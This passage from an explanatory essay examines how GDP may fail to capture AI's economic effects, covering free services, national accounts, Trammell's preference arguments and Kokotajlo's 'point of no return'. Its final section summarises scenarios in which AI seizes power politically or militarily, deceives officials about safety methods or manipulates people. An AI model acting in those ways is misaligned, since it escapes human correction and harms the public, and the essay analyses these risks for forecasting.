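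For 1995 to 2022, the barter method adds about as much for all free content as GDP-B adds for Facebook alone. The barter figures are much smaller because they leave out consumer surplus. If an app costs $10 per user per year to provide, and each user would need $500 to give it up, the barter method adds $10 per user and the total-income version of GDP-B adds $500.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that advertising revenue is a poor guide to what content is worth. Advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement, whether those people love the content or barely notice it. Wikipedia is valuable to its readers but carries no advertising. But GDP values a loaf of bread at its price, not at what a hungry person would pay for it. Valuing free content at cost treats it roughly the same way, which makes this method the better choice for measuring the size of the economy in a single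 year.

The two methods give closer estimates for AI. The rise in chatbot surplus between July 2025 and July 2026 equals about 0.2 percent of GDP, similar to the yearly addition from all free content between 2022 and 2025 under the barter method, though the periods and products differ. AI models are expensive to run, so a cost-based method captures more of their value than it does for a social network.

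### GDP, welfare and free television

A common objection to GDP-B is that GDP was never meant to measure welfare. Simon Kuznets, who developed the early US income accounts, warned in 1934 that "the welfare of a nation can scarcely be inferred" from such a figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree, and offer GDP-B as a companion to GDP. They also cite Paul Schreyer, the OECD's chief statistician, who suggested that people who use free services are producing leisure for themselves at home. On that view, GDP misses production as well as welfare.

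The objection is weaker for growth than for the level of GDP, because chained growth already includes the surplus from price cuts, and a cut to zero is an extreme case of that. But the difference between output and welfare matters for timing an AI takeoff. Christiano chose output partly because it indicates military power, and a chatbot that people enjoy talking to could add a great deal to GDP-B without adding to military power.

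Free goods are not new. Radio and television gave households free entertainment for decades, and GDP left out most of its value too. If the omission had always been the same size relative to the economy, correcting it would raise the level of GDP but not its growth rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that they cannot correct the older figures, because nobody ran choice experiments when radio and television arrived. Comparing GDP-B growth today with ordinary GDP growth in the 1950s would therefore be misleading.

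They give a similar reason for adding Facebook but not cooking or mowing the lawn. Traditional housework has probably changed much less over time than the use of digital services, so leaving it out distorts measured growth less.

The barter estimates go back to 1929, so they can be used to test the point about television. They show that free content has added more to growth since the internet arrived, but only by about 0.05 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2022. In an earlier paper, Nakamura and colleagues concluded that including free content would not come close to reversing the recent slowdown in growth. However, these estimates value television at cost. If 1950s viewers valued it as far above its cost as Facebook users value Facebook, GDP also missed a large gain then.

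## Where AI enters the national accounts

Many people use AI for free, but businesses and some households pay for it, and statisticians can trace these payments through the national accounts. How much of this spending counts toward GDP depends on who pays and what they buy.

*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a BEA working paper, works through three cases of business spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains how subscriptions, imported hardware and data centres fit into the same accounts. The table combines both sources, with invented amounts for the subscription, the server and the data centre.

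| Purchase | Entry in the accounts | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household pays $20 for a month of a US chatbot | Consumption | +$20 |
| A software company pays $25 for three months of an AI code generator | Intermediate input | None, unless the company's own output rises |
| A telecoms company pays $100 for a custom AI application | Investment | +$100 |
| The telecoms company develops the application itself | Investment: $50 of research and $50 of software | +$100 |
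| A cloud company imports a $100 server | Investment of $100, imports of $100 | None |
| A cloud company builds a $100 data centre with $60 of imported equipment | Investment of $100, imports of $60 | +$40 |

If the chatbot company pays $8 of the household's $20 to rent computing power, its own value added is $12, and the other $8 is the value added of the cloud company and its suppliers. If a law firm buys the same subscription, the purchase adds nothing directly to GDP, because the $20 is then an intermediate input, like the baker's flour.

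The custom application counts as investment because the telecoms company will use it for years, while the code generator does not because its licence lasts only three months. A business that rents AI by the month or by the query therefore adds less to recorded investment than one that spends the same amount on its own software, although the AI provider's spending on servers and research still counts as investment.

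### Imported servers and data centres

BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". When a US company buys a $100 foreign server, the purchase adds $100 to investment, and the subtraction for imports cancels it. GDP is unchanged because the server was not produced in the United States.

US companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, but most of the manufacturing and assembly happens abroad. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes the result as an unusual disconnect between the scale of AI investment and its effect on US GDP. But a server built in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's GDP, so imports change which country's output rises and don't reduce world output, the quantity in Christiano's test.

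A data centre affects GDP again once it is running. Computing services sold to households, governments or foreigners add to GDP, while those sold to US businesses are intermediate inputs. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP through their services as companies spent building them. This assumes high utilisation, current prices and sales to final users. Services sold to US businesses would raise GDP by the same amount only if those businesses' own output rose by that amount too.

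AI hardware also needs replacing after a few years. GDP does not subtract wear and tear, so a company that buys servers to replace old ones adds as much to recorded investment as one that buys the same servers to expand.

### AI that businesses buy

In Highfill and colleagues' third case, the software company uses its $25 code generator to write a custom program, which it sells for $100. The AI provider's value added is $25 and the software company's is $75. GDP is $100, the same as if the company had written the program without AI and sold it at that price.

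Highfill and colleagues warn that treating the $25 as AI's contribution to the program ignores any gain in the software company's productivity. That gain should appear in the company's profits, but the accounts don't separate it from the rest of the profits.

The gain reaches GDP if the company uses the time it saves to write more programs. It can also reach buyers as a lower price. If competition pushes the price of the program down to $80, nominal GDP falls by $20, and real GDP stays the same only if the price index records the cut. There is some evidence that AI lowers prices. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds that industries that use AI more intensively tend to charge less, partly because they spend less on labour and materials.

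Savings on purchased inputs can take longer to show up in GDP. Coyle and Poquiz mention the airline Qantas, which has used AI to plan routes that burn less fuel. Suppose an airline saves $10 of fuel on a flight and leaves fares unchanged. Its value added rises by $10, but if the fuel came from a domestic supplier, that supplier's sales fall by $10. GDP then rises only when the supplier finds another buyer or its workers and equipment produce something else.

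The accounts deliberately leave out intermediate inputs to avoid double counting, so an AI tool can spread rapidly through businesses without raising GDP, until those businesses sell more or charge less.

### Public services valued at cost

Public services such as state schooling have no market price, so statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide. Coyle and Poquiz expect this method to make the statistics seriously understate what AI does for the public sector.

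If a benefits office uses AI to process twice as many claims with the same staff and budget, its measured output does not change. Its measured output falls if it instead uses AI to process the same number of claims with half the staff.

The missing amount could be large. Suppose public services make up a fifth of the economy, and AI lets all of them do twice as much on the same budget. If their share stays constant, the growth formula gives a rise in real GDP of about 15 percent (a factor of 2 to the power 0.2), while valuing the services at cost gives no rise.

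Statisticians have tried to improve their measurements, particularly in health and education, by counting the services themselves. A count of claims would register the benefits office's improvement. But Coyle and Poquiz note that this work has often concentrated on the quantity of services and neglected their results. If AI helps a doctor reach the right diagnosis in the same ten-minute appointment, a count of appointments won't register the improvement.

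### Software that a company writes for itself

Software that a company writes for itself has no price either, so statisticians generally value it at what it cost to make, as they do other assets produced in-house. BEA's estimates of research and development investment, for example, come mainly from surveys of how much organisations spend on it.

Suppose a bank employs ten programmers, at $200,000 each a year, to write software for its own use only. An AI tool that costs $20,000 per programmer doubles the amount each can write. The bank can keep five programmers and write the same amount of software, or keep all ten and write twice as much.

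| | Before AI | Five programmers | Ten programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of programmers | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Cost of AI tool | none | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
| Recorded investment | $2.0 million | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Change in recorded investment | | −45% | +10% |
| Change in software written | | 0% | +100% |

Nominal investment would reasonably fall, since each piece of software now costs 45 percent less. The price index should also fall 45 percent, which would put real investment at $2.0 million with five programmers and $4.0 million with ten. But part of BEA's deflator for this software follows programmers' pay and other costs, which AI might not lower. If that part were the whole deflator and did not change, measured real investment would also fall 45 percent for the bank that writes the same software as before.

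The rest of the economy may make up the loss. If the five programmers who leave find equally paid work, they add $1.0 million of output elsewhere, and measured GDP is $0.1 million higher than before. The true gain is closer to $1.0 million, because the bank still has all its software and the economy also has the programmers' new work.

The national accounts also value AI companies' own research at cost. A company that spends $1 billion developing a model adds $1 billion to investment, however good the model is. If a better training method halves the cost of an equally good model, recorded investment in it halves too. A valuable model raises GDP by more than its cost only later, when the company sells the model's services.

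Coyle and Poquiz see a similar problem with songs, films and designs made by AI. Traditionally, creative works that earn money for several years count as investment, valued at either their cost or their market price. An AI song may cost almost nothing to make, so its cost is a poor guide to its value. Its market price is also hard to estimate, because it isn't obvious which existing songs to compare it with, or even whether to price music by the song or by the minute.

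### The 2025 international standard

Countries calculate GDP under a shared standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The 2008 version covers software and research but does not mention AI, according to *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, published by the UK's Office for National Statistics. The 2025 version has a separate category for AI software and counts data as an asset.

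The new treatment of data could raise GDP. Suppose a retailer pays its staff $10 million to collect and organise information about its customers. Under the 2008 standard, this spending is a cost of running the shops. Under the 2025 standard, the retailer has produced an asset worth $10 million, so investment and GDP are both $10 million higher. Growth would change less than the level of GDP if statisticians revise earlier years in the same way.

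The new standard also values data at the sum of its costs, including labour, purchased inputs, wear on equipment and, for companies that sell in a market, a mark-up for expected profit. Coyle and Poquiz object that this method can miss changes in the data's value after a company collects it. When AI models improve, the same records can become far more useful without anyone spending more on them.

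The economist Carol Corrado, who discussed their paper at a workshop on transformative AI, considers this objection not very relevant to national accounts (Corrado 2025, *Review of “Making AI Count”*). Companies use data for many purposes, and an estimate of the whole stock combines old data with new, which smooths out changes in the value of any one set. This is a good answer when some data gain value while others lose it, but it is weaker if better models make most data more valuable at once, because averaging would not remove such a widespread change.

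Corrado points out that the data proposal dates from the enthusiasm for "big data", before language models were trained on openly available text. The proposal remains useful for companies' private records but will capture little of what models learn from the public internet.

Corrado calls the new AI category "next to useless" for seeing AI in the accounts, because companies have built AI into products that people already used. Microsoft Office, for example, now includes the AI assistant Copilot. Statisticians could count Copilot as an improvement in Office or as AI software, and the size of the AI category would depend on their choice.

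International bodies aim for most countries to adopt the 2025 standard around 2029 or 2030. The UK was still using the 2008 standard in September 2026. If AI transforms the economy before the end of the decade, most of the first GDP figures to cover it will follow the older rules.

### Coyle and Poquiz's warning and Corrado's reply

Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP and productivity statistics will capture AI "poorly", even where people pay for it. Official statistics reflect a transformation only after long delays, because agencies must agree on new concepts before changing their classifications and surveys. Two UK surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of businesses were using or testing AI, but such surveys typically do not record how much AI businesses buy.

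They also argue that AI will change how businesses work in ways that purchases and sales do not reveal. If statisticians had tracked trade between industries during the Industrial Revolution, they would have seen cotton makers buying more steam engines and selling more cotton, but not the factory system replacing work at home. Similarly, a news organisation might have AI draft its routine articles and keep a smaller group of editors to check them. Official figures would show fewer people in the occupation "journalists and newspaper editors", but not that the remaining jobs had changed.

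Coyle and Poquiz describe cases like the free chatbot translation, where measured output falls but people are no worse off, as "output-saving technical change", a term from the economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura. Coyle and Poquiz accept that total output may eventually rise, so the effect is mainly a reason to distrust GDP during the transition.

Their main proposal is to collect more detailed data on tasks and time. A survey of how long people spend on each task could reveal AI's effects even where job titles, hours and sales had not changed.

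Corrado agrees that the statistics change too slowly. Official industry classifications still group software publishers with newspaper, book and magazine publishers, and the industry accounts don't report software publishers' inputs and output separately. This made it harder for Corrado to measure productivity in software production.

But Corrado defends the existing accounts as a way to measure AI's total effect. Economists learned a great deal about steam, electricity and computers from data on who produced the new equipment and who used it. Total factor productivity should likewise capture the costs that AI saves, even if it cannot show how AI saved them. Corrado, Filippo Bontadini, Jonathan Haskel and Cecilia Jona-Lasinio attribute about half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to the production and use of software and software research. Corrado takes this as a sign that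 AI has already had a very large effect.

That finding is stronger evidence for the method than for the conclusion about AI, because it covers all software and more than half of the period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The argument about total factor productivity is right where statisticians measure output separately from inputs, as they do for cars or restaurant meals, but it fails where they value output at cost and deflate it with input prices. In the bank example, recorded inputs and output both fall from $2.0 million to $1.1 million, so the bank's programmers appear no more productive than before.

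### BEA's planned statistics on the AI economy

Highfill and colleagues also describe how BEA could build a satellite account for AI. BEA would choose the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each is AI, and calculate what each industry contributes to AI production, employment and pay. It has already done this for the digital economy, which it estimated at 10 percent of US GDP in 2022.

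Estimating the shares is the difficult step for AI. BEA's detailed tables distinguish three types of powered circular-saw blade but have no category solely for AI. Trade figures combine AI chips with other chips, and the published accounts of a company like Nvidia may not separate US production from foreign production. The National Science Foundation first surveyed companies about AI research in 2019, when 2,590 reported spending money on it, but has not asked consistently since. BEA could buy private data, as it has for cloud computing. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, April 2026) repeats that better official data would take many years to collect.

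BEA nevertheless decided to publish early estimates. In June 2026 its director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy "this year", covering data centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities (Arora 2026). The working paper had treated data centre construction as something one could argue for including, so the estimate will depend partly on the choice to count it. No results had surfaced by early December 2026.

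A week before Arora's announcement, BEA (2026) used AI to illustrate a set of accounts that it produces with BLS. These accounts link the value of an industry's sales to what it spends on capital, labour, energy, materials and services. Applied to AI companies, they could show how much of the industry's growth comes from buying more servers and hiring more people, and how much comes from using them better. This breakdown would still depend on the price index for AI.

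The UK's Office for National Statistics is developing a similar account. One difficulty is deciding which country to credit, since a model can belong to a company in one country, run on servers in a second and serve customers in a third.

A satellite account of this kind would measure the production of AI and not what its customers gain, like the separate "AI GDP" that some economists have proposed. For the code generator, it would include the $25 licence but not the extra programs the software company wrote with it.

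## The case that real GDP does not track productive capacity

Better statistics could in principle close most of the gaps that free services, public services and in-house software leave in GDP. But Trammell argues that even with perfect data on every price and quantity, real GDP could show nothing unusual while the economy's productive capacity grew explosively. The argument, first published in February 2025 and expanded in August 2026, depends on how people's spending changes as they grow richer.

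### Homothetic preferences

Economists call preferences homothetic if the share of a person's budget that goes to each good depends on prices but not on income. Someone with homothetic preferences who spends 20 percent of a $10,000 budget on food would also spend 20 percent of a $10 million budget on it.

Real GDP behaves well if everyone has the same homothetic preferences and never changes them. Economists can then describe people's satisfaction with a utility function, U, that doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles. Shoppers buy each good until its price is proportional to its marginal utility, the satisfaction they get from one more unit. Leaving saving aside, marginal utilities can therefore replace prices in the growth formula:

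$$g = \frac{\sum_i p_i x_i g_i}{\sum_i p_i x_i} = \frac{\sum_i U_i x_i g_i}{\sum_i U_i x_i} = \frac{\Delta U}{U}$$

Here p is a good's price, x its quantity, g_i the growth of that quantity and U_i its marginal utility. In the middle fraction, the numerator is the rise in utility, and the denominator equals U because doubling every quantity doubles utility. Real growth is then the growth of utility, so more real GDP always leaves people better off. If one good adds 1 percent to growth this year and another adds 2 percent next year, the total is about 3 percent, regardless of which good grows first.

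Real preferences are not homothetic, since the share of spending that goes to food falls from nearly all for a starving person to almost none for a billionaire. In an October 2025 interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an economy in which people consume only horses. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would give their owner as good a life as a middle-class American has today. But an index that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles would exceed any figure for the modern American economy if there were enough horses.

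### Food and string quartets

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use an economy with two goods to show how far real GDP can diverge from productive capacity. At first people produce only food, and output per worker grows 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Musicians' productivity grows only 1 percent a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from either good in a day.

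To put numbers on this, suppose that c units of either good give c/(1 + c) units of satisfaction, so that even an unlimited amount gives no more than 1. People have 10 units of food each when quartets arrive, at a price just too high for anyone to buy. Workers then move from farming to music as musicians improve and food becomes plentiful:

| Years since the invention | Food's share of spending | Real GDP growth |
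|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 52% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 7% | 1.3% |

After a century, real GDP is about 11 times its starting level, whereas it would be 131 times that level if nobody had invented quartets. Yet people are better off with quartets. They eat nine times as much as at the start, which already gives them 99 percent of the satisfaction food can provide, and they also have music.

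None of this comes from poor measurement. The quartets enter the index at their reservation price, so the index misses no gain at their launch. The growth rates in the table are exactly what a chained index should show.

The problem remains if we treat GDP as a measure of production instead of welfare. The economy with quartets can produce everything the other economy can, because its musicians could all go back to farming. Its productive capacity is greater, but its real GDP is less than a tenth of the other's. This is a problem for Christiano's test, which uses output partly as a sign of what an economy could do if it switched to making weapons.

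### Path dependence

Suppose that people then gradually forget how to play, until the last musicians return to farming. The economy now produces only food, and as much of it as if quartets had never existed. But real GDP falls even further below 11 times its starting level instead of returning to 131 times, because the index counts the loss of the quartets at the large share of spending they had reached. Two economies with identical workers, technology and output can therefore have very different real GDPs because of their histories, which economists call path dependence.

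In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell described two versions of the United States that are identical, atom for atom, in 1950 and again in 2025. In one, the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Unless everyone has the same unchanging, homothetic preferences, measured real growth over the 75 years could be almost any figure, depending on the order of events in between, even with perfect measurement. Trammell concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". The interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physicists still call work a quantity, although the work needed to move something between two places can depend on the route. Ho's point about the word is fair, but GDP forecasts usually treat real GDP as a measure of where an economy has got to, and such a measure should not depend on the route.

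*Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, a satirical 2024 essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes an economy that starts with 10 units of good A at $1 each and 1 unit of good B at $10. People switch to 1 unit of A and 10 of B, which raises output at those prices from $20 to $101. The two prices then swap, and people switch back, which again raises output from $20 to $101 at the new prices. When the prices return to their starting values, the economy is back where it began, but chained real GDP has risen about 25-fold.

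This loop is a weaker objection to GDP than it looks, because it requires tastes to change or, as in the essay's mock policy proposals, a government to push people into buying. In the second year people could have afforded their original basket but chose the other one, and in the fourth year they could have afforded that other basket but chose the original. Nobody with fixed tastes would freely do both. The quartets example is more troubling because it only requires people to tire of having more of the same thing.

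### When every good becomes free

In the first example, quartets slow GDP growth because musicians' productivity never rises as fast as farmers'. In a second example, Trammell removes that limit, and production of every good eventually explodes.

There is an endless series of goods, each with its own date on which it becomes free and unlimited. Before then, a unit costs an amount equal to the number of years left. People value all the goods in the same way and get at most 1 unit of satisfaction from each. With the budget in Trammell's example, they buy only goods that will be free within a year. The table follows one good through that last year:

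| Years until free | Units each person buys | Spending on it (average good = 1) | Annual growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 289% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 434% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2,171% |

Spending on the good rises while it is becoming affordable and then falls as people get enough of it. Its growth accelerates without limit in the last months, but by then they spend almost nothing on it. Spending times growth comes to about 400 percent in every row, so real GDP grows at a constant 400 percent a year. (The rates are continuous, and the 400 percent itself has no significance. If the goods took a century each instead of a year, GDP would grow 4 percent a year.)

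Books work a little like this. Anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so production of that book has in a sense exploded, but readers now spend their money on new books. The economist James Bessen has documented a similar rise and fall in the spending shares of several important kinds of goods. Trammell tentatively suggests that this pattern helps to explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady, though he said in the Epoch AI interview that the idea needed more quantitative study. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) reaches a related result: if a constant number of new goods is introduced each year, measured GDP can keep growing without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what people consume.

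In the free-goods example, GDP growth stays constant because goods become free at a constant pace. If AI made them become free ten times as fast, and nothing else changed, GDP would also grow ten times as fast. The example proves that explosive growth in every good need not show up in GDP, but not that GDP would fail to register a sudden increase in the pace at which goods become free.

### Wentworth's argument and output at old prices

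Wentworth made a related argument in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, yet Wentworth expects that a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made one at all. The essay explains the gap using an example economy that makes only apples and brass. Both cost $1 a unit at first, and people buy 3 units of each. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it. Output has tripled if measured at the old prices, but has grown only 36 percent if measured at the new ones.

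Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, because the others have become too cheap to count for much. The smooth growth of real GDP is therefore almost no evidence that an AI takeoff would be smooth. Even after a huge jump in AI, some goods, such as Old Master paintings, would remain hard to produce, and they would dominate real GDP.

The reasoning fits GDP at recent fixed prices better than the chained GDP that the United States has published since 1996. Wentworth acknowledges the difference but thinks the long-run lesson is similar. For the apples and brass, though, BEA's Fisher formula shows growth of 102 percent, which is much closer to a tripling than the 36 percent at recent fixed prices. A chained index gives an improvement a large weight if it happens while people are still spending a lot on the product. The paintings are also a poor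 example, because GDP counts only new production, not the resale of old works.

One reader replied to *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that GDP is often right to give a low weight to goods whose prices have fallen sharply. Wine from the year 2058 is impossible to buy today at any price, and in 2059 it may cost very little. Judged by its fall in price, it will be one of the most revolutionised goods in history, but nobody would call its arrival a transformation. The reader argued that the weight should depend on how much people want more of a good, which prices reflect reasonably well at any given moment, but conceded that prices do not measure how much life has improved over several decades.

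Another reader imagined a pill that gives people 30 more years of health. GDP rises a lot if the pill starts out very expensive and gradually gets cheaper, but if it is cheap from the start, GDP rises little and could even fall as healthcare spending collapses. The reader concluded that GDP growth has "slow takeoff built in as an assumption".

Wentworth proposes valuing output at an old year's prices. GDP at 1960 prices would indicate how strange the present would look to someone from 1960, so future output at today's prices should indicate how strange the future would look to us. Fixed prices also remove path dependence, because the same basket of goods always has the same value. Wentworth does not claim this method would measure welfare, and notes that it would be hard to say what a smartphone should have cost in 1960.

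Trammell objects that valuing output at old prices can make a trivial change look like explosive growth. If somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, people near a beach would get free juice, and the economy would otherwise be much the same. But at $2 a litre, the juice would be worth more than 20 million times current world output. This objection rules out old prices as a general measure of progress. The same flaw produced Whelan's 37 percent growth rate for 1998 at 1970 prices. Old prices might still be useful for a few goods that matter in themselves, such as energy or computing power, but counting the units is simpler.

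### New goods or the utility function?

Trammell's February 2025 version applied the argument to automation. In its example, an economy with one good grows 2 percent a year until a new technology automates all production and makes a second good possible. Productivity then grows 30 percent a year for 14 years, with the extra capacity going into the second good. After that, output of the first good doubles every year, but productivity in the second stops improving. By then the first good accounts for only one sixty-seventh of spending, so GDP grows 1.5 percent a year instead of the 100 percent it would have grown without the second good.

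A critic replied that the result came from the utility function, not the new good. People in the example tire of the first good but never of the second. Even if both goods had always been available, people would have bought none of the second until they were rich enough, then moved their spending to it, and GDP growth would still have slowed. Automation that sped up production of both goods equally would raise growth, just as in the past. On this view, the example is another case of Baumol's cost disease, and its importance depends on whether people's wants really change so sharply as they grow richer.

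Trammell accepted that it could be called a version of Baumol's cost disease, but thought the critic had missed what was new. Economists usually expect a slow sector to hold back growth because it contains work that only people can do. Here, machines do all the work and growth still slows. A slowdown that followed automation would not be a coincidence, because the advances that automate existing production would probably also lead to new goods that people would otherwise never have made. The free-goods example also answers part of the objection, since people in it value every good in the same way.

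The critic is right that the argument depends heavily on the utility function, but it is reasonable to assume that people can get enough of a good, since this happens in ordinary life. The assumption that new goods will be slow to multiply is weaker. Trammell accepted that they might instead multiply unusually fast, which would raise GDP growth, but would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost from automation.

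In the February example, GDP also rises about 67-fold in 14 years before growth slows to 1.5 percent. Christiano's four-year doubling would occur early in that period, so anyone using his test would notice the transformation long before GDP stopped reflecting it.

### Living standards in the past

The most obvious objection to Trammell's argument is that GDP has been a good guide so far. People usually live better in countries with higher GDP, in booms rather than recessions, and today rather than in 1800. Trammell accepts these correlations but argues that none of them shows what would have happened if technology had taken a different path.

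Suppose people can invent goods only in a fixed order, and the output of each grows more slowly than the last: food at 5 percent a year, string quartets at 2.5 percent, haircuts at 1.67 percent, and so on. With n goods, long-run GDP growth is 5/n percent. Each invention makes people better off but lowers growth, so the path with the highest GDP has the lowest welfare. Yet historians in that world would find the same three correlations as in ours: at any moment, richer countries have more of every good; bad harvests lower both GDP and welfare; and both rise over the centuries.

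In reality, some new goods, such as semiconductors, advance quickly. Trammell gives two reasons why a greater variety of goods might still hold growth down. A fixed number of researchers must divide their effort among more products, so each product improves more slowly. Producers also learn by making things, so they may expand an established product faster than one barely past the prototype stage.

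Some evidence suggests that these problems already affect the measurement of ordinary growth, but the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2023) studies the long shift of spending towards services. If this shift happened because people grew richer or their tastes changed, and not because relative prices changed, Baumol's cost disease has been twice as important for the paper's measure of welfare as for chained output. Chained figures would then overstate welfare growth, the opposite of what happens with the quartets.

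Trammell and Jones try to avoid GDP altogether by using the value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If people would pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses. People who enjoy life more should be willing to pay more to keep it, whether the enjoyment comes from food, new goods or clean air. The growth of lifetime utility is then

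$$g_W = g_{VSL} + \rho - i$$

where g_VSL is the growth in the value of a statistical life, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and i is the interest rate. The last two terms adjust for changes in how much an extra dollar is worth to people. For 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put these at 6.0, 1.0 and 4.7 percent a year, so lifetime utility grew 2.3 percent a year.

That makes lifetime utility more than five times as high as in 1940, while conventional calculations from consumption show it roughly doubling. But each extra percentage point on the interest rate lowers annual growth by one point. If the right rate is 4 points above that on short-term government debt, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The method is a promising way to include new goods, but its results are too sensitive to the interest rate to establish yet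 how far GDP has diverged from welfare.

### How fast GDP might grow after full automation

Trammell still thinks that if machines produce everything, the natural central estimate is for GDP growth to peak at a million to ten million times today's rate. The argument about self-replicating robots implies roughly the same peak if machines can multiply as fast as octopuses do.

A second argument for explosive growth is that robots working 100 times faster than people could complete the next thousand years of economic history in ten. GDP would then grow about 100 times as fast as today, if growth would otherwise have continued at its current rate for a thousand years. Trammell finds this argument powerful too, but points out that some discoveries depend on long chains of steps that extra robots cannot carry out at the same time. Robots might also take technology in a different direction, for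 example by inventing new goods faster than they improve old ones.

These doubts make Trammell's range enormous. Assuming full automation, there is a one in four chance that growth peaks at less than ten times today's rate, and a one in four chance that it peaks at more than a trillion times today's rate. It could even be slower than today. Adding the one in three chance that something in fixed supply limits growth first brings the total chance of a peak below ten times today's rate to

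$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Some of these limits would not reflect a limit on what machines can make. If people spent most of their income on renting natural beaches, GDP would grow slowly because nobody can make more beaches. Banning beach rentals would make people worse off, but GDP growth would become explosive again, just as GDP would grow faster if a government banned string quartets.

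The probabilities are Trammell's personal judgements about a world very different from any economists have studied. Even 25 years of 30 percent growth would make output about 700 times larger, a bigger gap than the one between subsistence and a modern middle-class life. Nobody knows how people that rich would divide their spending between more of the same goods and new ones. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell thought it would be "pretty weird" for growth to stay near its current rate indefinitely after full automation. But he didn't think it would be crazy for growth to stay fairly low for a while after the world began to look remarkably different.

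## The case that the decisive events come before GDP moves

Even if statisticians could measure real GDP perfectly and publish it every morning, it might give no warning of an AI takeoff. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people could lose the ability to change how AI turns out before GDP growth rises at all.

### The point of no return

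Kokotajlo calls this moment the "point of no return". *The date of AI Takeover*, a companion essay, describes it as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. No AI needs to hold political power yet. Kokotajlo gives three examples:

- A company has built a superhuman AI but keeps it isolated, because nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals people intend. Rivals will soon release their own versions, and there is too little time to talk them out of it.
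- Weaker AI systems are making so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing down, while safety research falls further behind.
- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so partisan that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

Output may already be rising in the second example, so GDP can move but do so too late. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence gradually over several years.

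Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of better AI. Each would follow from certain AI abilities after some delay, and Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect the abilities or the delays to be the same for both. Growth could therefore accelerate years before or after the point of no return. Kokotajlo likens predicting AI from GDP trends to predicting fossil fuel use from temperature trends.

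The drawback is that nobody can observe a point of no return the way they can look up world output. Kokotajlo accepts this because he prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else.

### Eight ways it could come first

Kokotajlo lists eight kinds of scenario in which the point of no return comes before growth accelerates, and allows for others that nobody has thought of:

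- All the important skills arrive together, so AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply.
- AI takes over by political or military means. The necessary skills may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. They may also be useful at a much higher price. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but not too expensive to advise a political faction.
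- AI only neutralises its opponents, for instance by persuading officials that a faulty safety method worked. Many respected people would already be telling them so.
- People who dismiss the risk use weaker AI to win the argument about it.
- Rival superpowers keep their best AI research secret, so it doesn't spread through the economy.
- Persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that societies can no longer solve the problem.
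- Somebody uses AI to cause a catastrophe, which may be easier than accelerating growth. Several governments can already destroy much of civilisation, but none can make the world economy grow 9 percent a year.
- AI research tools improve so fast that by the time one generation has raised growth, a later and more dangerous generation already exists.

Almost none of this argument depends on flaws in how GDP is measured. In seven of the eight scenarios, growth stays normal because the economy hasn't changed yet, so even a perfect index would show normal growth. Secret research is a partial exception because a military AI programme, like other public services, would enter GDP at what the government spent on it, however powerful the result. A commenter suggested another exception, in which AI builds things or manipulates people without paying anybody. Kokotajlo agreed and said a whole category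 of such arguments was missing from the essay.

A long list of scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen, but AI could also be useful in many ways, so one might expect some growth to come first. Kokotajlo replies that speeding up the world economy might require automating roughly 30 percent of the tasks people do, and that AI capable of this could probably also cause one of the disasters on the list.

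The 30 percent is a guess, but Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rough idea of its effect on output. If tasks making up 30 percent of costs became free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, output would rise about 17 percent if the displaced workers stayed idle and 66 percent if they all moved to equally productive work. Both figures fall short of a doubling, so AI could do nearly a third of the world's work without triggering Christiano's test.

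### European conquest and the Industrial Revolution

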